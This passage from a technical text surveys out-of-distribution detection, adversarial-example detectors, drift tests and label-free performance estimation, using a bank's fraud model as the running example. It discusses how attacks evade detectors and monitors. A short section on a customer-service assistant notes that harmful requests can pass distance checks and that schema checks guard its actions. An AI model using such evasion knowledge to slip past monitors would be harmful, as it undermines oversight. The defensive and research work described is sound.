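All the scores so far ignore the model, so they treat an odd value in an unimportant field like an odd value in a crucial one. Out-of-distribution detectors, which look for inputs from a different distribution than the training data, often use the model's own calculations instead. A neural network gives each class i a raw score sᵢ and converts the raw scores into probabilities. The simplest detector flags an input if the highest probability,

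max over i of exp(sᵢ) ÷ sum over j of exp(sⱼ),

is low. The energy score uses the raw scores directly:

energy = −log(sum over j of exp(sⱼ)).

A higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Raw scores of 5 and 0 give a top probability of 99.3%, as do raw scores of 10 and 5, but the energy is about −5 for the first pair and −10 for the second. Unlike the probabilities, energy therefore reflects the overall size of the raw scores.

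These two scores take almost no extra computation, because they use outputs the model has already produced. They can flag an unfamiliar input whose individual fields look ordinary, if the model has no strong evidence for any class. But a low probability may also mean that a familiar input is hard to classify, and a model can be confidently wrong. In Ferdous's tests, confidence barely fell on photographs too dark for the model to recognise.

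Other detectors apply the Mahalanobis distance or the nearest-neighbour score to the network's internal features, the intermediate values it calculates to make a prediction. These detectors use what the model has learned to distinguish, but they depend on that particular model. *GraphRectify* (2026), a proposal for transferring detectors between networks, points out that a new network can change the number and distribution of the values a detector receives. A bank that retrains its model may therefore have to refit its detector too.

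### False alarms and genuine rarities

Suppose fraudsters repeat a successful purchase 20 times a day, as in the bank's inventory, and a detector flags 95% of these payments but only 1% of all others. It sounds accurate. On a normal day it flags 19 of the 20, along with about 100 of the other 9,980. Only 16% of its alarms are correct. In general, if a share b of payments is corrupt, and the detector flags a share t of these and a share a of the rest, the share of correct alarms is

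bt ÷ (bt + a(1 − b)).

For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag no more than 0.19% of ordinary payments. The same detector would do better against the cents fault because that fault is five times as common, affecting 100 payments a day. About half of those alarms would be correct.

False alarms also accumulate across checks. Fifty independent rules that each flag one in a thousand ordinary payments would together flag almost 5% of them, or nearly 490 a day. Reviewing these at five minutes each would take one person about 40 hours.

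Some false alarms come from legitimate inputs that really are unusual, rather than from bad luck or a badly chosen limit. If a customer buys a grand piano for €60,000, the purchase will have an extreme z-score, few neighbours and a short path in every isolation tree. Each score is correct, because the purchase is very unusual, but someone still has to find out whether it is an error, fraud or a legitimate purchase. False alarms also affect the same people repeatedly. A nurse who works nights and travels often will trigger more of them than someone with an office job.

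### Why attacks can look normal

Karunanayake and colleagues rank kinds of shift by how far they move inputs from the training data. Adversarial examples are the smallest shift, smaller than a change of style or setting, so there is little for a check based on distance in the original fields to detect.

Scores from inside the model can do worse than guessing at detecting attacked images. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors on such images. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random attacked image a more abnormal score than a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On ImageNet, with a standard attack that makes many small adjustments, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.001. It almost always rated the attacked images as more normal than ordinary photographs,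 probably because the attack had pushed the network's raw scores for a wrong class to extreme values. Reversing the score would catch this attack but would pass the unfamiliar images that the energy score was designed to find.

On the same attack, a Mahalanobis score based on the network's features had an AUROC of 0.9995. But against another attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, its AUROC was 0.49. Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate, although the attacks were not designed to fool them. Only two detectors, both based on the Mahalanobis distance, detected some of the attacks.

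Attackers who try to evade detection are harder to stop. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten published detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than people had believed, even against an attacker who did not know about the detector. All ten failed against an attacker who knew how they worked. On images of handwritten digits, some detectors forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes, but on colour photographs the altered images still looked the same as the originals. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties thought to give adversarial examples away were products of particular attacks.

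Later defences fared little better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites an evaluation that tested thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke them all. The paper finds no current defence satisfactory for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detection seems easier than classification, since a detector only has to notice that something is wrong and does not need to recover the right answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is smaller than it seems. In his definition, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust up to a distance ε on a given input if it labels the original correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Anyone with such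 a detector could build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input received. If it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose an attacker has moved an input by at most ε/2. The search always finds an input the detector accepts, because the original is within the search range and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered input, so it is at most ε from the original. Within that distance, the detector never accepts an input with the wrong label, so the label must be right.

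Suppose the bank's detector is robust to changes of up to €10. A fraud of €502 arrives as €497, and the detector rejects it. The bank then tries every amount from €492 to €502. The detector must accept the original €502, and it must label as fraud any amount it accepts. This search gives the bank a classifier that withstands changes of up to €5.

Tramèr used this result to check the claims made for 14 published detectors, and found that 12 of the claims implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. For example, one detector's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% for changes up to a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Either these detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or the claims were wrong. Most of the detectors had been tested only against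 fixed attacks, and researchers later broke many of them.

Despite the proof, a practical detector could exist without a practical classifier of matching robustness, because the search in step 2 can require too much computation. The search takes about a thousand tries when only the amount can change, one for each cent, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and nobody knows how to search all their combinations efficiently. Tramèr doubts that this explains the published claims, because existing evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does.

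The factor of two also gives detection a modest advantage. Detectors and classifiers with mathematically guaranteed robustness fit this pattern closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 4 steps per colour value, and one detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% against changes of up to 8. However, Tramèr considers the comparison less meaningful for guaranteed defences, since extra computation can plausibly strengthen the guarantees.

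The proof also needs a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that two changes made in succession never move an input farther than the sum of their sizes. The usual measure for a sticker or patch on a picture, the size of the altered area, does not have this property. More importantly for the bank, the theorem covers only detectors that judge each input by its contents alone, which excludes a detector that also uses a run of refused payments on the same card as evidence. The theorem also concerns attackers who find the worst possible change. A detector that fails against them may still stop people who rotate pictures or guess at amounts, the kinds of attackers that Yuan and colleagues found in practice.

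### A recent detector

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, combine the two approaches, measuring how unusual an input is only in the respects that affect the model. Their score for an input x is

Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x).

Here f is the model's output, such as the probability of the predicted class, and ∇f is how that output changes with a small change in each input value. ∇log p, which a separate image-generating model estimates, points in the direction that would make the input more typical of the training data. Δf measures the curvature of the output. The score averages zero over the training distribution, so a different average in production indicates a shift. Rotating handwritten digits lowered the classifier's accuracy and raised the average score, while moving them sideways changed neither.

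Results for single images were much weaker. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for TASTE and four older scores. The unrelated images show things like house numbers, textures and rooms.

| Detector | Corrupted images | Attacked images | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.612 | 0.358 | 0.803 |
| Energy | 0.626 | 0.355 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.588 | 0.582 | 0.819 |
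| Nearest neighbours | 0.615 | 0.465 | 0.829 |
| TASTE | 0.619 | 0.614 | 0.765 |

TASTE did best on attacks, but its result of 0.614 is not far above guessing. For both corruptions and attacks, a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly would misclassify about 87% of the other. The figure for corruptions is low partly by design, because the score is meant to ignore harmless changes and the test includes mild corruptions.

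The average for attacks also covers a wide range of results. Against AutoAttack, TASTE's AUROC was 0.479 when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps, 0.654 at 4 steps and 0.861 at 8, so the attacks closest to ordinary images were the hardest to detect. A version of TASTE for ImageNet reached 0.774 on attacks, but took about 124 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for the highest class probability. All the attacks targeted only the classifier, so these figures probably overstate how well TASTE would do against an attacker who knew about it.

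The bank may not be able to use TASTE. The method requires measuring how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and many fraud models are collections of decision trees, whose output stays constant and then jumps as the input changes.

### Free text

A language model accepts any string of characters, so nobody can list the permitted values. If the bank adds an assistant that answers customers' messages, the bank can still check each message's length, character encoding and language. It can also convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measure the distance to the nearest past messages. This will find garbled text from a broken web form and questions on subjects the assistant has never handled.

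A distance check will find few attacks, because a polite request for another customer's balance is very close to thousands of legitimate questions about balances. It can also flag an honest customer who pastes in an unusual document, such as a letter from a Finnish solicitor. A classifier trained on known harmful requests should do better, but attackers choose its inputs too, so the bank should test it against people who know how it works.

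Tramèr's theorem is also less useful for text, because the number of changed characters is a valid distance but a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewording it completely can leave its meaning the same.

The bank can, however, impose a schema on the assistant's actions. If the assistant can move money only by filling in a form with an account, a payee and an amount, ordinary software can check each field, including whether the account belongs to the logged-in customer. These checks work regardless of how the customer phrased the message, but they can't catch a wrong answer in prose, which has no fields to check.

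## Testing batches of inputs for a shift

Some corruptions are visible only in a group of payments. For example, 20 near-copies of a successful fraud on the same day look unusual, even though each one looks ordinary by itself. To find such changes, a drift monitor repeatedly compares recent production inputs with a reference batch from a period when the model worked well. It usually uses a two-sample test, which measures how much the two batches differ and calculates a p-value, the probability that two batches from the same distribution would differ at least that much.

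At the 5% significance level, the test raises an alarm if the p-value is below 5%. A bank that runs the test daily should therefore expect about 18 false alarms a year. The test's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when the distribution has changed. The test needs no fraud labels, so the bank can run it on the day the payments arrive.

### Tests on one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares cumulative distributions. If F(x) is the share of payments with an amount of x or less, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two batches:

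D = max over x of |F_production(x) − F_reference(x)|.

If 60% of the reference payments but only 57% of the production payments are €40 or less, and the gap is smaller at every other amount, D is 0.03. For batches of n and m records, the test raises an alarm if

D > c × √((n + m) ÷ nm), where c = √(½ ln(2 ÷ α))

and α is the significance level. At the 5% level, c is 1.36, so two batches of 10,000 payments must differ by more than 1.9 percentage points.

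The test handles only one number per record. For data with several features, the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes running it on each feature separately. But testing 100 features a day at the 5% level would raise five false alarms a day on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of features, here to 0.05%, which raises c to 2.04. This keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to 5% at most, but makes real shifts harder to detect.

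Credit-scoring teams more often use the population stability index (PSI). They divide a feature into groups, such as ten ranges of amounts, and compare each group's share of the reference batch, q, with its share of the production batch, p:

PSI = sum over groups of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q).

The population stability index (PSI) is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between two batches in both directions. A popular rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 indicates no substantial change and one above 0.25 indicates a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead.

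Such fixed limits don't depend on batch size, a weakness that du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) discuss in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. With ten equal groups and a very large reference batch, the PSI for 100 payments from an unchanged distribution would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time, but for 10,000 payments it would practically never do so. The PSI is also infinite if a group is empty in one batch but not in the other, so a single payment in a new merchant category can trigger an alarm.

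The KS test has the opposite problem in large batches. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank compares two samples of 100,000 customers, and the share of men has risen from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, so the test raises an alarm over a change that most practitioners would ignore. One alternative they discuss is the overlap, which takes the smaller of the two samples' proportions in each group and adds these up. Here it is 99.5%, which is easier to interpret than a p-value. Subtracting the overlap from 100% gives the total variation distance between the grouped distributions.

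None of these measures identifies the cause of a shift. If a new lender looks up everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign, every customer gains a credit enquiry. A scorecard that counts enquiries will then rate more customers as risky, although nobody's risk has changed.

### Tests on whole records

If a faulty join assigns each customer's monthly spending total to a different customer, the distributions of spending totals and purchase counts stay the same. Only the relation between the two changes, so no test on a single feature can detect the fault.

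Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It needs a measure of how similar two records are, usually

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² ÷ σ),

which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ determines how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The squared MMD is

average k within production + average k within reference − 2 × average k between production and reference.

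If both batches come from the same distribution, a production record is on average as similar to a reference record as to another production record, and the three terms cancel out. To get a p-value, a program pools the records, splits them at random into two new batches many times, and counts how often the new batches differ at least as much as the real ones. With 10,000 records in each batch, the calculation covers about 200 million pairs of records, so large systems use a faster approximation.

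Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the batches apart, as *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes:

1. Label each reference record 0 and each production record 1.
2. Shuffle the records and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.

If the inputs have not shifted, the classifier is no more accurate than chance. Its accuracy on n test records then approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 50% and variance 1/(4n). With 10,000 test records, an accuracy above 50.8% is significant at the 5% level.

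*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out two weaknesses of using classifier accuracy as the test. The records used for training can't contribute to the final accuracy, and accuracy can only change in steps of one record, which somewhat reduces the test's power. However, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) proved in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* that when two normal distributions differ only in their means, a test based on the accuracy of a simple linear classifier detects the difference at the best possible rate as the data grow.

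### Tests on the model's outputs

The monitor can also compare the model's predictions in the two batches. A KS test works for predicted probabilities. For yes-or-no decisions, the chi-squared test compares the observed number of each decision with the number expected if nothing has changed:

χ² = sum over decisions of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected.

The bank's model normally flags 100 of the day's 10,000 payments. In the stress test described earlier, the cents fault raised this to about 129. If a long reference period has established the normal rate of 1%, χ² = 29² ÷ 100 + 29² ÷ 9,900 = 8.5. This is well above the 5% limit of 3.84, so the test raises an alarm. If the reference batch is only one other day, with 100 payments flagged, χ² is 3.7 and the test raises no alarm, because the reference count is also uncertain.

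Testing one output instead of 100 features avoids the need for a Bonferroni correction, and it ignores changes in features that the model hardly uses. But du Pisanie and colleagues warn that the average prediction may stay the same if one feature shifts towards lower predicted risk and another towards higher risk.

### Why rare outliers escape

Under Huber's contamination formula, with a share ρ of the production data coming from another distribution R,

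F_production(x) − F_reference(x) = ρ × (F_R(x) − F_reference(x)).

The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the gap is never larger than ρ, however extreme the outliers are. For two batches of n records each, the gap can reach the alarm limit only if ρ is at least c√(2 ÷ n), which means

n = 2c² ÷ ρ².

For a ρ of 1% at the 5% significance level, n is about 37,000 records in each batch, or about 83,000 with a Bonferroni correction for 100 features. At these sizes, the measured gap is about as likely to fall below the limit as above it, so reliable detection takes more data. Halving ρ quadruples the number of records needed.

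The bank receives 10,000 payments a day, so it can't expect a KS alarm on the first day of the cents fault. It would need about four days of payments, or more than eight with the correction. A larger reference batch would reduce the number of production records needed, but the bank would still need about 18,000 even if it knew the reference distribution perfectly.

The KS test does badly here because it counts how many payments lie on each side of an amount, regardless of how far away they are. The mean depends on that distance. The following table compares four checks on one day's payments, using a 5% significance level, or a threshold of 0.1 for the PSI, and assuming that the bank knows the normal values precisely.

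| Check | Change needed for an alarm | 1% of amounts in cents | 50 frauds lowered from €502 to €497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean amount | €4 | Up €49.50 | Down €0.025 |
| KS gap in amounts | 1.4 points | Just under 1 point | 0.5 points |
| PSI of amounts, ten equal groups | 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0 |
| Payments flagged | 20 | Up 29 | Down 40 |

The cents fault hardly changes the PSI because it moves 1% of each group's payments, nearly all of them into the top group, which grows from 10% to only 10.9% of all payments. The lowered frauds stay in the top group, so they don't change the PSI at all.

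Of the four checks, only the number of flagged payments detects the lowered frauds, and this is in the worst case described earlier. If only 15 more frauds got through, the number would fall from 100 to 85, which is within the normal variation for a single day. The bank might also misread the drop, because fewer alerts could mean that fewer people are attempting fraud.

The tests on whole records miss rare outliers for similar reasons. When a share ρ of the data changes, the squared MMD is only ρ² times what it would be if all the data had changed, or one ten-thousandth for a ρ of 1%. Moving the outliers farther away makes little difference, because their similarity to ordinary records can't fall below zero. At best, a classifier recognises the 1% of production records that have changed and guesses the rest, which gives an accuracy of 50.5%. Distinguishing that from 50% takes about 27,000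 test records.

Splitting the data can help if the corrupted records share a source. Suppose all 100 payments in cents came through one processor that handles 500 payments a day. The fault would affect 20% of that processor's payments, and the KS gap would be close to 20 points. That is above the alarm limit for 500 payments, which is about 6 points, or 8 if the bank tests 20 processors separately and corrects for the number of tests.

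*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to moderating toxic comments. It measures how the language of all comments changes, and separately tracks attacks on people's identity, the model's uncertainty and the toxic comments that the model is likely to miss. On two sets of comments, these narrower monitors detected risks that the overall measure missed.

A check designed for one corruption can be far more powerful than a general test. The 20 daily near-copies of a successful fraud make up 0.2% of payments, so the KS test would need about 920,000 records in each batch, or three months of data. If no merchant normally receives more than three payments of nearly the same amount in a day, counting such payments would reveal the fraud the same day.

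### The *Failing Loudly* experiment

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests in an experiment that later studies still use as a benchmark. They altered test images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The alterations included adding noise, rotating images, removing images from one class and applying a simple gradient-based attack. They applied most of these alterations to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They then measured how often each method detected the shift at the 5% significance level, using samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

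Most of the methods first reduced each image to a small set of numbers. The best one used the class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier and ran a KS test on each, with a Bonferroni correction. These are the shares of runs in which it detected the shift:

| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
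| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate rotation, movement and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The method detected far fewer shifts when a smaller share of images was altered. With samples of 1,000, it detected 84% of the shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one in ten. Even with samples of 10,000, it detected only 66% of the shifts that affected one in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may be more suitable when few records are affected. Most of the corruptions in the bank's inventory affect at most 1% of payments.

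The tests also detected a shift between MNIST's original training and test sets, which nobody had altered and which are supposed to be random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. This difference did not noticeably harm the classifier, so detecting a shift does not establish that it is harmful.

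A classifier trained to tell the batches apart detected 21% of shifts with 100 images and 51% with 1,000, while the best method detected 47% and 70%. But the classifier can also show what has changed, because engineers can look at the records it most confidently assigns to production. Rabanser and colleagues do this only after the test has raised an alarm. The bank could do it every day. With the cents fault, those records would all have huge amounts, even if the classifier's accuracy were still too close to 50% to raise an alarm.

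The 83% for adversarial images is weak evidence about attackers who know about the monitor, because the gradient-based attack targeted the classifier and was not designed to keep the distribution of the classifier's outputs normal. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly do not offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks. When a program reduces an image to a few numbers, many different images give the same result, so it is easy to construct a shift that leaves those numbers unchanged.

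### The Trendyol study

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the *Failing Loudly* experiment and then tested the methods on data from Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. They reran three of the original methods and obtained similar detection rates, but left out the best one, which uses the classifier's outputs.

Adversarial shifts were the hardest for these three methods to detect. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, KS tests on individual pixel values and on random combinations of pixels never detected them, and MMD detected them in 7% of runs. When only 10% of the images were adversarial, the typical p-value stayed above 5% for every method and sample size. The attack changes each pixel only slightly, so the distribution of pixel values stays nearly the same. The attack is much more visible in the classifier's outputs, which it is designed to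 change. This gives the bank a reason to monitor the model's outputs as well as its inputs.

The larger experiment used 137.5 million rows from a table that feeds Trendyol's recommendation system. The researchers first checked which columns contained any information and found that 148 of the 158 numeric columns contained only zeros, including those for users' actions and shopping carts. The bank should run the same check, because a column that has always been zero never triggers a drift alarm.

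The table had no outcome column, so Pullu and colleagues created one. At first, a row's label depended on whether the table recorded any visual similarity between a collection of products and a given item. Later in the data, some labels depended on textual similarity instead. The researchers divided the rows into 50 consecutive buckets of about 2.75 million rows each and compared each bucket with a fixed reference sample, testing ten input columns and the label together. The experiment changed only p(y|x), not the inputs, so it tested whether concept drift could be detected with labels, not whether covariate shift could be detected.

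The best method was a fast approximation of MMD. It raised an alarm in 80.4% of the affected buckets and 3.2% of the unaffected ones when the researchers changed 5.2% to 10.3% of all labels. It detected nothing when they changed only 0.29% to 0.57%. These figures come from one run per scenario, and the researchers set the alarm limit using some of the unaffected buckets they later used to count false alarms.

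One of those buckets, bucket 25, shows why more data doesn't always make small shifts detectable. Its MMD was about 20 times the usual value, although the experiment had not changed any of its labels. The study counts this as a false alarm, but the bucket's collections really were different, averaging 19% more products than those in the reference sample. The bucket also largely determined the alarm limit, which made smaller shifts harder to detect. This is the masking effect described earlier, with a whole batch as the outlier.

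The KS test on each column raised an alarm in every bucket, affected or not. The columns included item and owner identifiers, one with about 5.9 million different values. The program compared the first 10,000 rows of the reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each bucket, and these contained different identifiers. The resulting gap of about 20 percentage points hid the gap of about 6 points caused by the changed labels. Pullu and colleagues recommend sampling both batches in the same way or leaving out the identifiers, but have not yet tested either. The bank could make the same mistake by comparing early-morning payments with a reference batch from the whole day.

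The bank can't use labels as the study did, because its fraud labels arrive too late. Pullu and colleagues suggest including the model's predictions if they are available. Predictions can make a change in the inputs easier to detect, but they can't reveal a change only in p(y|x). A fixed model calculates its predictions from the inputs, so if the input distribution stays the same, the prediction distribution does too.

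These monitors therefore cannot detect an attack that preserves the distribution of inputs. Solozobov showed this with 590,540 online transactions. Combined monitors for features, scores and uncertainty raised an alarm in every test window when he added noise to three features. The same monitors missed a change in the relation between the features and fraud that left the features' distribution unchanged.

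### When to block a batch

Many companies retrain their models automatically on the latest data, so a corrupted batch can damage the next version of the model as well as current predictions. Validating the new version on held-out data from the same batch may not help, because those data probably contain the same fault. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta decides whether to use a new model version after such a batch. The company risks keeping a stale model in use if it blocks new versions too often, and releasing broken ones if it blocks them too rarely.

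Meta's engineers had first set an alarm for any feature whose share of filled-in values dropped by more than 30%. It produced so many false alarms that they silenced it. With tens of thousands of features, a few are nearly always broken, and most of those hardly affect the model. Shankar and colleagues therefore developed a system called GATE, which looks for unusual behaviour in groups of related features. It works on partitions, which in their study are single days of data:

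1. For each feature, calculate six statistics for the day: the share of filled-in values, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of different values, the share of the most common value, and the Wasserstein-1 distance from the previous day.
2. Convert each statistic into a z-score, using its mean and standard deviation over the previous seven days.
3. Group correlated features and average the sizes of their z-scores within each group.
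4. Compare the day's averages with those of the most similar earlier days on which the model worked well, and raise an alarm if the distance is unusually large.

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between two cumulative distributions. Unlike the KS gap, it depends on how far the values have moved. For the cents fault it is €49.50, equal to the rise in the mean, because the fault only increases amounts. Comparing against individual earlier days also lets the system match a Saturday with other Saturdays instead of with an average of the whole week.

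Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on about a month of data from each of two Instagram systems with at least 20,000 features. They counted a day as a failure if the model's loss or calibration error rose too much, or if users clicked on far fewer posts. The engineers wanted alarms on 90% of failing days (90% recall), so the researchers compared the methods at that level. On average, GATE's precision, the share of its alarms that fell on failing days, was 2.1 times that of an earlier nearest-neighbour method.

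The improvement was larger on the first system (2.9 times) than on the second (1.3 times). On the second system, 44% to 59% of days were failures, depending on the definition, so even a poor method would often be right. The first system had only about five to ten failing days, so the 2.9-fold improvement is uncertain.

The researchers also tried a version of the KS test and found that it raised too many false alarms. They argue that its statistic can be large even if only 1% of the records are outliers. Their version stores 99 percentiles for each feature and seems to compare their values. Outliers that make up 1% of the data can move the 99th percentile almost without limit, which would explain the false alarms. In the ordinary KS test, those outliers would produce a gap of at most one percentage point.

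Grouping the features also helps engineers find the cause of an alarm. In one case, a model with more than 10,000 features had performed badly for several days, and most of the features had at least one unusual statistic. The most unusual group was mostly audio features, which led the engineers to a bug in the handling of sound.

How precise the alarms need to be depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the bank retrains its model every night. Skipping one night means missing one extra fraud, while retraining on a corrupted batch means missing 20 before engineers restore the old version. Skipping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of corruption is above one in 20, so even an alarm that is right only one time in ten would be worth acting on if the response is automatic. If engineers have to investigate each alarm, they will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten and may silence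 the system, as Meta's did.

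## Estimating the damage when labels are missing

A drift alarm shows that a model's inputs have changed, but its predictions may not have got worse. Leest and colleagues point out that a failed join that empties a whole group of columns may hardly matter, while a short delay in updating one feature can do substantial damage. Predictions can also get worse without triggering an alarm. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added noise to COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A drift test on single features missed a subtle change in the age column that raised the model's false positive rate.

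Comparing predictions with outcomes measures the damage directly, but fraud labels take days or weeks to arrive, and borrowers default months after taking out a loan. Solozobov calls this delay the blind period. Regulated institutions are also slow to change their software, so it can take six months or longer to confirm a suspected problem. Some outcomes never arrive. If a lender rejects an applicant, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid.

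### Why every estimate needs an assumption

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that no amount of labelled reference data and unlabelled production data is enough to determine a classifier's accuracy in production without an assumption that determines p(y|x) there. In one example, covariate shift and label shift explain the same new inputs equally well but imply different error rates for any classifier.

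*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) lists the usual assumptions, including covariate shift, label shift and sparse joint shift. Under sparse joint shift, the outcomes and a few features may change together, but the other features keep the same relation to them.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. It recalculates the model's score on labelled reference data, giving more weight to the kinds of record that have become more common. The weight is the density ratio

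w(x) = p_production(x) ÷ p_reference(x).

Suppose that 20% of the bank's payments used to be online and 40% are now. Each online payment in the reference data gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2, and each payment in a shop gets 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. In the reference data, the model caught 17 of 25 online frauds and 23 of 25 frauds in shops, a recall of 80%. The weighted recall is

(2 × 17 + 0.75 × 23) ÷ (2 × 25 + 0.75 × 25) = 75%.

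With many features, simple counting no longer works. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, obtain the weights by training a classifier to tell the two batches apart, as in the classifier two-sample test:

1. Use the classifier to estimate h(x), the probability that a record comes from production.
2. Give each reference record the weight (n_reference ÷ n_production) × h(x) ÷ (1 − h(x)), where the n's are the sizes of the two batches.
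3. Calculate the model's recall, accuracy or other score on the weighted reference records.

If the two batches are the same size, h is 2/3 for an online payment, which again gives a weight of 2.

The method also needs every kind of production input to occur in the reference data, and its estimates become unstable when the batches differ greatly. If one reference fraud has a weight of 30 and the other 49 each have a weight of 1, catching that one fraud raises the model's estimated recall by 38 percentage points.

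### Adding up the model's own probabilities

The bank can also estimate recall from a calibrated model's probabilities. If the 100 payments the model flags have an average fraud probability of 40%, and the other 9,900 have an average of 0.1%, the bank should expect about 40 caught frauds and 10 missed ones, a recall of about 80%. Covariate shift can break calibration, so Białek and colleagues recalibrate the probabilities on reference data weighted to resemble production, a method they call PAPE. They prove that the error in PAPE's accuracy estimate is no larger than the remaining calibration error.

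PAPE was tested on 959 combinations of models and US census datasets, in batches of 2,000 records. The table gives the average error of each estimate as a multiple of the score's usual variation between batches of that size.

| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Calibrated confidence | 1.08 | 1.03 |
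| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Chance alone would produce an error of about 0.8, so the best methods had little room to improve. When the score changed by less than two of these units, assuming no change was accurate enough.

The poor result for thresholded confidence is a reason not to choose an estimator by its published record. Garg and colleagues, who proposed the method, set a confidence threshold so that the share of reference inputs below it equals the model's error rate on those inputs. They then estimate the error rate in production as the share of production inputs below the same threshold. In their tests on image and text data, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that averaging the model's confidence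 beat more complex estimators in many cases, but that the ranking depended heavily on the case.

### Optimal transport

Importance weighting suits a change in the population. Optimal transport suits a fault that changes the recorded inputs but leaves the outcomes alone. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, use it as follows:

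1. Pair production records with reference records so that the total distance between partners, usually the squared distance, is as small as possible.
2. Give each production record its partner's label.
3. Score the model's predictions on the production records against these labels.

Suppose three subscribers to a music service listened for 10, 6 and 2 hours a week, and only the last one cancelled. The service now records 5, 3 and 1 hours for three subscribers. The optimal pairing matches 10 with 5, 6 with 3, and 2 with 1, so the method predicts that only the last subscriber will cancel. This is reasonable if a fault has halved the recorded hours. If people are actually listening half as much, the subscriber with 3 hours may behave more like the earlier subscriber with 2 hours, who cancelled. Importance weighting would support the second conclusion because it relies on reference subscribers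 with about 3 hours.

Decker and colleagues prove that if the fault changes each input's outcome probabilities by at most ε, the estimated loss is off by at most 2ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that the pairing correctly reverses the fault, but a program has to estimate the pairing from the data. When they added fog, noise and other damage to images, more than 85% of the transferred labels were correct. The bank would need much higher accuracy, because only 0.5% of its payments are fraudulent. If even 1% of the labels were wrong, there would be more wrong labels than real frauds.

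Their method can also help find the cause of a loss. It changes only some features of a production record back to the values in its partner record and measures how much the estimated loss falls.

### Looking for disagreement

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, ask whether the training data settle how a model should classify the new inputs. If classifiers can fit the training data equally well and still disagree about a new batch, the model's predictions on that batch are little better supported than the alternatives. Their test, Detectron, works as follows:

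1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the model. Reward it for correct labels on the training data and for disagreeing with the model on the new batch. Make the reward for disagreeing on the whole batch smaller than the reward for one correct training label.
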